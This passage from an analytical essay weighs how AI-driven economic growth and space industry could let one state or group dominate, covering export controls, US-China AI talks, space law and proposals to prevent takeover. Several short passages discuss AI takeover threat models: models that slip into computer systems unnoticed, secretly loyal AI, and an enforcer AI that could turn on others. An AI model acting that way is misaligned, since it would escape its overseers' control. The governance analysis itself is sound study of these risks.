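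Growth might also run out of room before it becomes as fast as Davidson hopes. He and Hadshar calculate that the number of robots would be doubling in less than a day by the time Earth could hold no more of them. Their calculation starts with fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and ends with 10^14, an increase of about nine orders of magnitude. The rest of the economy has much less room to grow, only about thirteen doublings on the energy test. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it would shrink from one year to about two and a half weeks over those thirteen. That is still extraordinarily fast, though Davidson and Hadshar warn that other equipment could hold the robots back.

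Davidson's guess therefore holds up well if the leader starts with about three quarters of world output, or if its growth accelerates as sharply as his equation implies. It fails for a bloc with ordinary learning rates and only a bare majority of world output, which is what the United States and its allies have today. This analysis leaves out diffusion, which would make the leader's task harder.

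### A weaker power that goes to space

Stone responded to the emphasis on Earth by pointing out that the strongest economy there might not be the first to build solar collectors around the Sun. A country far behind could put its resources into collectors instead of trying to catch up on Earth, and it could overtake the leader if it invested enough or started early enough. In Stone's view, economic strength on Earth is mainly useful for winning the contest in space or keeping others out of it.

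The gap in energy makes this plausible in principle. A project that starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors near Mercury's orbit generates about three gigawatts. It would have to double its collectors 26 times to match the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is the most that any leader confined to the planet could ever have. That takes 17 years if the collectors double every eight months, and a little over two years if they double every month.

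For most of that time, the leader on Earth would be far stronger. It could build its own collectors, probably faster, because it would have more money and factories. It could also threaten the weaker power at home. The weaker power's best chance is that the leader is complacent or badly distracted.

The argument works against a leader but not against an actor that already has a decisive strategic advantage, because such an actor could stop the launches. Stone also concedes that energy is not everything, writing that he would be scared if he controlled a Dyson swarm with AGI and somebody on Earth had superintelligence. The argument therefore applies only if the weaker power is behind in wealth but reasonably close in AI.

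### Leaving for another star or building around the Sun

Stone gives other stars almost no weight, based on a comparison between two actors around 2040 who both want the galaxy. One sends a totipotent craft directly to Alpha Centauri, where it mines asteroids and builds a Dyson swarm to power launches to thousands of other stars. The other mines asteroids and builds a Dyson swarm around the Sun before launching to other stars.

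Stone thinks the second actor would reach most stars sooner, spend less at the start and be harder to obstruct. The first actor has no swarm to power its launch, so it would probably use lasers on the ground or in orbit, and might need them again to slow the craft down on arrival. The second actor, building around the Sun, could block the beam during launch, so that the craft never reached its intended speed, or during the slowdown, so that it flew straight past Alpha Centauri. Rockets wouldn't need a beam but are very expensive, and Stone notes that even a proposed antimatter mission would take about 40 years to go a third of the way.

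The dates support Stone's argument if the early craft is slow. A sail that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2040 and brakes using starlight takes 75 years, arriving in 2115. On Stone's slowest estimate, the other actor completes its swarm in 2100. If it then launches a probe at half the speed of light, the probe arrives around 2109. On his fastest estimate, the probe arrives around 2069.

But a small, fast craft might leave before anyone could interfere. Armstrong and Sandberg's 20 kg fusion craft would need so little energy that it could leave without a swarm. If the launch took minutes, a rival would have to be ready in advance to block it. The craft would brake with its own rocket, so nobody could make it overshoot by cutting off a beam. If it left in 2040 at half the speed of light, it would arrive around 2049, when work on the swarm around the Sun would have barely begun.

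This objection depends almost entirely on how small a replicator can be. If a replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, launching it would require a swarm, and Stone's argument would hold.

Even a successful early launch would gain less than it seems. With a 20-year head start at half the speed of light, the early actor could be sure of arriving first only within 20 light-years, a region of about a hundred stars. Beyond that, the owner of the Sun's swarm could overtake it with faster probes. The owner could also attack a young settlement. But a settlement that survived long enough to build its own swarm would probably be hard to conquer, and the Sun's owner would no longer dominate everything. An early launch is therefore a poor way to win the galaxy, though it might prevent anyone else from winning it while using few resources. In the probability table, this would move cases from the Solar System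 column to the last one.

### How much this century settles

In his essay on persistent path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here means how widely the possible outcomes are spread, from wonderful to terrible, and it falls as events rule some of them out. He attributes most of the expected fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

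Stone thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take 20 to 60 years, so the contests on Earth and in the Solar System could both be over by about 2120. These figures seem to imply that almost nothing would be left undetermined by then, whereas MacAskill leaves two thirds of the variance undetermined in 2100.

They could both be right, because we could know who will control the future without knowing how good it will be. Suppose two powers are equally likely to win. On a scale of value from 0 to 100, futures under one power average 60 and futures under the other average 40, with a standard deviation of 14 in both cases. The total variance is about 300. Learning who won removes 100 of that, or about a third. The rest remains because the winner could still do many different things.

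MacAskill's estimate also covers outcomes without a dominant actor. Individual countries could use AGI to enforce their constitutions indefinitely, and people able to choose exactly what their descendants value might make today's moral opinions permanent without any government forcing them to. He still expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than the rest after an intelligence explosion, even if no very small group seizes control.

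He also describes how dominance could become permanent before anyone takes control of the Solar System. A world government might at first be secure for only ten years. In that time, it could make itself secure for another 20, and then use those years to secure another 40. He calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity. An AGI could maintain the arrangement, and the government could store copies of the original AGI in several places to check later versions against. The government would need to keep rivals from escaping into space, but it would not have to build a swarm first, so space matters less to it than to a country whose lead is only economic.

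The decisive moment could therefore come well before anything looks locked in. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, who wrote a constitution in the eighteenth century. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on its liberal ideas, the founders will have helped steer the very long-run future.

### What measurements could change these figures

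All of these figures are judgements. Stone did not derive his 70% from data, MacAskill gives no calculation for his estimate of a third, and the 40%, 30% and 5% are only an illustration. According to a note introducing the forum copy of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* reports that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points of growth. If they are right, "nobody dominates" deserves much more than 40%, at least for this century.

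Some of the quantities behind these judgements can be measured, including how far the leading country's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's and how long rivals take to copy a new machine. If the lead grew from months to years and copying slowed, a winner on Earth would become more likely. If open models and stolen designs kept the lead short, it would become more likely that someone wins elsewhere in the Solar System or that nobody wins.

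Robot production will show how large m is. If the cost of robots halves each time their number doubles, growth could accelerate about as sharply as in Davidson's equation, and Earth probably has room for one economy to outgrow the rest. If halving the cost takes three doublings, even a leader with 60% of world output may need to expand into space to do so. How quickly factories can reproduce their own value also matters. American manufacturing now produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which Forethought takes to imply a doubling time of about two years before allowing for AI. If that time fell to a few months, every head start would be more valuable, on Earth and around the Sun.

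For space, engineers could estimate how hard particular machines would be to build, an approach that Epoch AI says has had some successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that worked. A similar study of self-replicating probes could bound their mass, and so test whether a small early launch is realistic.

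The most useful number for the Solar System may be the share of its own mass that a factory in space can make from local material. At 90%, every ten tonnes of new factory require one tonne launched from Earth, so whoever controls launch controls how fast everyone's industry in space can grow. At 99.9%, one tonne from Earth is enough for a thousand tonnes of new factory, and rivals could stop the growth only by stopping the first few shipments.

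## What the order of the arenas means for governance

Stopping a few early shipments of machinery would be much easier than disarming a nuclear power, yet few people work on how to do it. So even if Earth is the arena most likely to produce a winner, it need not deserve all the effort. The value of a little more work on an arena is roughly proportional to

P × T × S / E

P is the chance that the arena produces a dominant actor, T is how much difference good policy could make there, S is the chance that rules made now will still hold when they matter, and E is the effort people already put into it. Dividing by E assumes that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before.

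Suppose P is 40% for Earth and 12% for the Solar System, a hundred times as many people work on Earth as on space, and rules for space are a tenth as likely to last. If policy could make an equal difference in both arenas, extra work on space would be worth three times as much as extra work on Earth. If space policy could achieve only a tenth as much, extra work on Earth would be worth over three times as much. Nobody knows these inputs well enough to say which case is right.

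People who know the field disagree mostly about tractability. *Space Governance is not a cause area* (JordanStone, 2025) describes space governance as a speciality that helps with other problems, such as conflict between great powers, much as diplomacy does. A commenter who expected to help award research grants in the area replied that the problem is tractability more than neglect, because everyone in the space sector already knows that testing anti-satellite weapons is a terrible idea, but states do it anyway. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but not ordinary anti-satellite weapons, though the commenter thought a treaty had banned them since 1966. The tests therefore show that states failed to agree on a rule, not that they failed to enforce one.

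Reducing the chance of a winner on Earth would also mean that more contests are decided in space. If the chance of a winner is 40% on Earth and, when nobody has won earlier, 30% in the Solar System and 5% among the stars, somebody wins in about 60% of cases. Halving the chance on Earth lowers that total only to 47%, because some of the contests that nobody wins on Earth produce a winner in space.

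The best argument for putting Earth first is that governments and companies are making choices about AI now, whereas Stone expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060.

### What each measure on Earth does to a lead

The table separates a leading country's lead over its rivals from a small group's lead over its own country's institutions, because a measure can shorten one and lengthen the other.

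| Measure | Country's lead over rivals | Small group's lead at home |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Longer | Unchanged |
| Selling access to the best models | Slightly shorter, while sales last | Shorter |
| Publishing the models' weights | Shorter | Shorter |
| Checks on coups | Unchanged | Harder to use |
| Outside evaluation | Easier for others to see | Easier for others to see |
| Slowdown by everyone | Worth less, if copying continues | Worth less, if institutions keep up |

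The United States tightened its export controls in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX covers hundreds of times that number.

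The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not import. A smaller gap seems to remain because the limit applies only to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a company could perhaps rent fewer chips at each of many unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a frontier model, which needs closely linked chips, but the company could still run many copies of such a model.

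Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the government has dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights, which was part of a set of rules it never enforced. American companies may therefore find it easier to place their models in allied countries, even as China's access to chips shrinks. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy and that its own chip industry was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could preserve an American lead for some time. But they also give China more reason to build its own chips, and they do not stop it from copying American methods.

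Whether a longer lead is good depends on whose dominance one fears. Davidson thought that extended chip controls were the most likely way for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such controls therefore make Chinese dominance less likely but American dominance more likely.

The effects of sharing access depend on what is shared and with whom. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't get its weights, so the owner can cut the customer off in a crisis. A country that runs the model on its own chips can keep using it. Rivals would gain most from open weights, but so would criminals. A government worried about coups could instead give strong models to its courts, legislature and auditors, which would narrow the gap in access at home without giving the models to everyone.

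The White House accord of September 2026 helps only indirectly against coups. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies that signed it agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls should include checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

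Such checks could catch an AI that was already acting on its own, but they might miss a secret loyalty. To find one, auditors would probably need access to the training data and to records of who had ordered changes. Auditors would have even less chance of stopping a president who wanted AI systems loyal to himself. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump created the force in October. It does not solve this problem, because an executive body is poorly placed to restrain the head of the executive. Congress could require government AI to refuse illegal orders and let someone outside the executive test it.

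Outside evaluation lets others see the size of a lead without changing it. A follower that knows the leader is far from a decisive capability has less reason to attack the leader's data centres. But an evaluation showing that the leader is close to one could provoke an attack.

The United States and China have made a small start on sharing information. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed in September to hold talks by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says they also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, which is much less than letting the other side test the models.

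After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. In 2024, Xi had agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

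Such a promise could slow the automation of armed forces, and so slow the conversion of an AI lead into military power. But a single person giving the order would satisfy it, so it would not replace the safeguard of needing thousands of soldiers, whose refusal has stopped coups. It would also be very hard to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without a person in charge, and a software update could remove human control.

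A slowdown would need much closer checking. If the leader pauses alone, rivals catch up. If everyone slows down, the effect depends on whether copying slows as much as invention. If it does, the leader keeps the same advantage and everyone reaches each stage later. If engineers and spies keep working at their usual speed, the followers gain. For example, a seven-month lead makes an economy 128 times as large as its rival if both double every month, but only 1.5 times as large if they double every year.

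This suggests limiting the growth of robotic industry as well as AI research. Factories and power stations are easier to monitor than ideas because satellites can see them. National regulators would have to enforce the limit on their own companies, and foreign inspectors would have to check the results. Neither superpower seems close to accepting this. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which Bessent still describes as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

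### What space law allows

Every major space power has joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space and the bodies in it are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. A state therefore cannot come to own an asteroid by mining it for long enough.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on "national" appropriation also covers private companies' claims to asteroids. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. A company's property claim would also be worth little unless a state enforced it, and a state that did so would arguably be appropriating the asteroid.

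Lawyers disagree more about material that someone has already removed. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where no state owns the water but fishers own what they catch. Opponents point to Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries and leaves it free for all of them to use. They argue that a miner who takes everything from an asteroid prevents others from using it.

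The United States adopted the fishing view in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. It entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the asteroid resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty or exclusive rights over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed laws that also let companies own what they extract.

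Signatories of the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, likewise affirm that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) reported 76 signatories in September, and Vietnam has since become the 78th, according to NASA. China and Russia have not signed.

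The accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty, but they still matter legally because lawyers interpret treaties partly by how the parties behave. Seventy-eight governments acting on the American reading make it look more normal, but they cannot impose it on governments that object.

The accords also provide for safety zones, temporary areas around an operation where others should coordinate with the operator to avoid harmful interference. On a small asteroid, a zone around one mine might cover the whole body. The zone would be legally temporary but would last as long as the mine, and a self-replicating mine might keep running until it had consumed the entire asteroid. Stone expects an early dispute at the Moon's south pole, where the United States and a Chinese-Russian partnership both want bases and disagree about how to claim a site.

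He argues that building a Dyson swarm is already "completely legal", even as a way to seize power, because every step has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe orbits the Sun and collects its energy without legal trouble. Companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions brought asteroid material back to Earth, and few people objected when the space agencies kept it.

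However, the two missions that set these precedents returned only about 5 and 120 grams. Half the asteroid belt, enough for a swarm of thin foil collectors, has about 10^22 times as much mass. A court that accepted the sample returns would not have to accept mining on that scale. A swarm that captured nearly all the Sun's light would also look very much like appropriation by use. Article IX requires states to have due regard for one another's interests and to consult before activities that could cause harmful interference. No plausible reading of that duty would permit a complete inner swarm if it warmed Earth by anything like the 140°C that Peters calculated.

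Stone is therefore right about the first few square kilometres of collectors, provided the builder's own government authorises them, but probably wrong about the finished swarm. Unfortunately, other states could stop the project most easily at the start. The treaty has no inspectorate or compulsory court, and Article IX gives other states a right to consultation but no veto. A state can also withdraw on one year's notice. If its industry in space doubled every month, it would grow 4,000-fold during that year.

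### Rules that could stop a takeover in space

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | How someone might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload inspection | Launch regulators, with foreign inspectors at launch sites | Disguise replicating machines as ordinary mining equipment |
| Monitoring of self-replicating industry | An international agency, with states acting on its reports | Build where telescopes cannot see well |
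| Delay of large-scale extraction or settlement | The states that control launch | Split a project among several nominal owners |
| Temporary agreement | The parties, by suspending their own restraint | Prepare to expand on the day it ends |
| Agreed shares | A shared registry, backed by the other owners | Grow stronger than the other owners and ignore it |

Payload inspection could begin with existing institutions such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which already reviews many payloads for danger to the public, national security and American treaty obligations. But an American inspector works for one of the governments that might seek the advantage, so other states would want their own inspectors at the launch site.

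A simple ban on self-replication would be easy to avoid, because few machines will be able to copy every part of themselves. Inspectors should instead ask how much of its own mass a factory could make from local material, and treat 99.9% very differently from 90%. They could have checked the world's 325 orbital launches in 2025, but SpaceX's plans for orbital computing would require about 27 flights a day. Inspectors would have to sample those flights or rely on AI, and missing one payload might be enough for the inspections to fail.

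An agency could catch some of what the inspectors missed, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for civil nuclear material. It should pay most attention to how fast an operation is growing, because a small plant that doubles every month can soon be more dangerous than a large one that doubles every year. The agency could use infrared telescopes to look for an operation's waste heat, and send spacecraft to visit it.

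Current law would give the agency little help. Article XII lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis, but it does not cover collectors flying freely around the Sun. The separate treaty on registering spacecraft applies to launched objects, so it may not cover collectors that machines make in space, which would be nearly all of a swarm. A short agreement could close both gaps without settling who owns anything.

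Delay would give humanity time to make larger decisions. Toby Ord has proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would work out what it values before settling the stars. States could ban extraction above a certain mass, or ban interstellar probes that can reproduce, while allowing scientific missions. States have done something similar in Antarctica, where a 1991 protocol bans mining and lets any party call for a review from 2048.

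Delaying space settlement by a century would waste only about one fifty-millionth of the Sun's remaining output, since the Sun has about five billion years left. People alive during that century might lose a great deal, though, including the chance to move industry off Earth. The United States and China could enforce a delay for now because they control most launches. But, as Stone acknowledges, a world government set up for the purpose might be extremely stable and never allow settlement.

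Governments might accept a temporary agreement more readily, since they would not have to decide forever. Each party could hold back as long as the others did, but this works only if they detect cheating quickly. With doublings every eight months, a party that cheated for six months before being discovered would be 1.7 times as large as an equal rival that started expanding then. With monthly doublings, it would be 64 times as large. The agreement's end is also dangerous, because everyone could spend the final year preparing to expand. Keeping the agreement in force until the parties replaced it would reduce that danger but make the agreement less temporary.

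Countries could address the division of resources directly by agreeing on shares. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reserves positions in geostationary orbit for every member country, including those that cannot yet use them. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed for certain minerals must identify two areas of equal estimated value, and an international authority can reserve one for developing countries. But the United States never joined the seabed regime, and in 2025 it began preparing to issue its own licenses for mining in international waters.

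Solar energy is so plentiful that a leader could agree to give up half the Solar System without noticing any difference in its ordinary consumption. If everyone alive had an equal share of the Sun's output, each person would have about 2,300 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. But the leader would also give up the power to dominate the others, which might be what it wanted to keep. Countries without launchers would also need a right to lease their shares, or the shares would be useless to them.

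### Whether early rules would last

Stone argues that laws written now can be useful even if, as people often object, their effects fade long before they reach a civilisation that might last billions of years. A rule against one actor seizing the Sun's energy has to last only until the danger of seizure has passed, and nobody has to predict what a distant civilisation should value.

If states had a 3% chance of abandoning a rule in any year, the rule would have a 40% chance of lasting 30 years, but only about one chance in 17 trillion of lasting a thousand. Thirty years would cover the start of a swarm on many of Stone's timelines. But the risk would not stay at 3%, because states will be most tempted to abandon the rule when it matters most. The Outer Space Treaty has survived for 59 years partly because nobody could make a fortune by breaking it.

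The objection that AI will settle the matter first is harder to answer. If somebody gains a decisive advantage on Earth, they can keep or discard space law as they please. If nobody does but everyone has superintelligent advisers, those advisers could probably write better rules than today's diplomats.

Even then, earlier rules would affect where negotiations began. A company that had spent twenty years acquiring safety zones and mines under American law would instruct its AI to defend them. Developers may also train AI systems to obey the law, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose. If the law were permissive, a law-abiding AI could still help its owner take the Solar System.

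Governments may also find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead. Those that might end up behind have reason to limit the winner, but they lose bargaining power once the winner is obvious. This argument is weaker than it would have been a decade ago because SpaceX already has a long lead over its nearest competitor. But China could reasonably expect to close that gap with automated factories, and neither China nor the United States knows which of them would build better machines for asteroids.

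Bad rules could last too. A detailed property code written mainly by today's space powers might turn a few early mines into permanent claims on most of the Solar System. Agreements to inspect, report and wait therefore seem better than a final division drawn up now, though an early promise that nobody will take nearly everything may be worth making.

### Whether to prevent dominance at all

The best reason to keep power divided is that nobody knows what the ideal future would be. Stone thinks there is only a 10% to 30% chance that humanity will work through the hard moral questions successfully. If a single ruler gets them wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. Several independent societies could try different answers, people might be able to move between them, and groups that wanted different things could trade.

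Dividing power among several states does not guarantee freedom, though, because a lasting balance among dictatorships would protect every dictator. Rivals may also cut corners on AI safety because each fears the others, so a world that avoids domination by one state could still lose control to an AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a different view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and wanted the United States and its democratic allies to develop it first. He argued that a comfortable lead would also let them slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage. They could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

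Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a coalition of democracies that secured its chip supply, scaled up quickly and denied key technology to its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and access to AI as a reward, to give more countries reason to join. He acknowledged that the advantage might be temporary.

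This case is strongest when an authoritarian state would otherwise dominate. If democracies held back and China, or a small group that had seized another state, took the lead instead, power would still become concentrated. Democracies that took the lead would also have voters, courts and allies to restrain them, at least at first.

But a lead of seven months would leave little time for caution, and rivals might sabotage the coalition's data centres because they could not know that it meant its dominance to be temporary. That dominance would also give anyone able to seize the coalition's leading government from within more reason to try, and the allied democracies might then be as helpless as everyone else. Amodei's company would be among the most powerful suppliers to such a coalition, which does not make his argument wrong but gives others reason to check it carefully.

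A temporary advantage could also become permanent if the coalition took the Solar System's resources in proportion to its output. Its members could show that they did not intend this by agreeing, before they won, to limit their share. If they refused a limit that would barely lower their living standards, other countries would have good reason to think they wanted to rule. On balance, the argument supports building enough strength to prevent someone else's dominance much more than it supports seeking dominance.

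Stone worries about what happens if nobody takes control, and is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe. Civilisations separated by many light-years would develop different values and could fight one another. Some might create enormous numbers of suffering digital minds, and others might cause a disaster that spread through the whole galaxy.

His candidates for such a disaster include self-replicating weapons, ideas dangerous enough to ruin any civilisation they reach, and vacuum decay, in which space itself would collapse into a more stable state and the change would spread at the speed of light. If each of N independent star systems has a chance p of starting one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

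1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and there are a billion systems, we should expect about a thousand of them to do so, and the chance that none would is practically zero. Ord makes the same point about time. If people settled 100 billion systems, every century would contain 100 billion centuries' worth of any risk that nobody could defend against.

The formula exaggerates the danger because it treats p as known and each system as independent. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, no number of settlements can cause it. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that galaxy-wide catastrophes are possible, roughly the view Stone reports among others in his community, should put the total risk no higher than 25%. Stone's own estimate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the day. Civilisations might also all conclude that they should not destroy the galaxy, especially if they all used similar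 AI systems.

His worry about war is weaker still, since he expects defenders to have a large advantage and conflicts to be rare. But the same advantage makes his worry about suffering more serious. If one settlement used its star to torment digital minds, its neighbours could do little to stop it.

Coordination before settlement would reduce these dangers without requiring everyone to share all their values. The settlers could agree on a few prohibitions and send out AI systems that followed them, which would be much easier while they were all still in the Solar System. Stone also considers limiting how many star systems any owner may hold, so that none could gather enough energy to start a catastrophe. A powerful enforcer would stop anyone who exceeded the limit.

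That enforcer could become the problem it was meant to solve. If a defender needs only a fifth of an attacker's energy, as Stone guesses, the enforcer needs more than five times the resources of any owner it may have to subdue. To defeat ten allied owners of equal size, it would need more than fifty times the resources of each. In a galaxy with 100 such owners besides the enforcer, it would control over a third of all resources and could conquer the others one at a time. It might do so because its programmers made a mistake, its goals changed over thousands of years, or somebody captured it.

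The same difficulty would arise earlier, on Earth. A body that could stop any country from building superintelligence would need power over both the United States and China. If the two governments supplied that power together, they would constrain each other but might jointly dominate everyone else. Letting one body inspect and several others use force would reduce this danger. So would an unarmed monitoring system that can warn everyone, which Stone also discusses for space. Such a system would protect people only if enough states were willing and able to act on its warnings.

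The more powerful a project becomes, the more power an enforcer needs to stop it. Regulators can stop a rocket launch with ordinary legal authority, and if they fail, other states can still threaten the owner's cities and factories. Once a swarm produced more energy than Earth uses, stopping it might require a second swarm.
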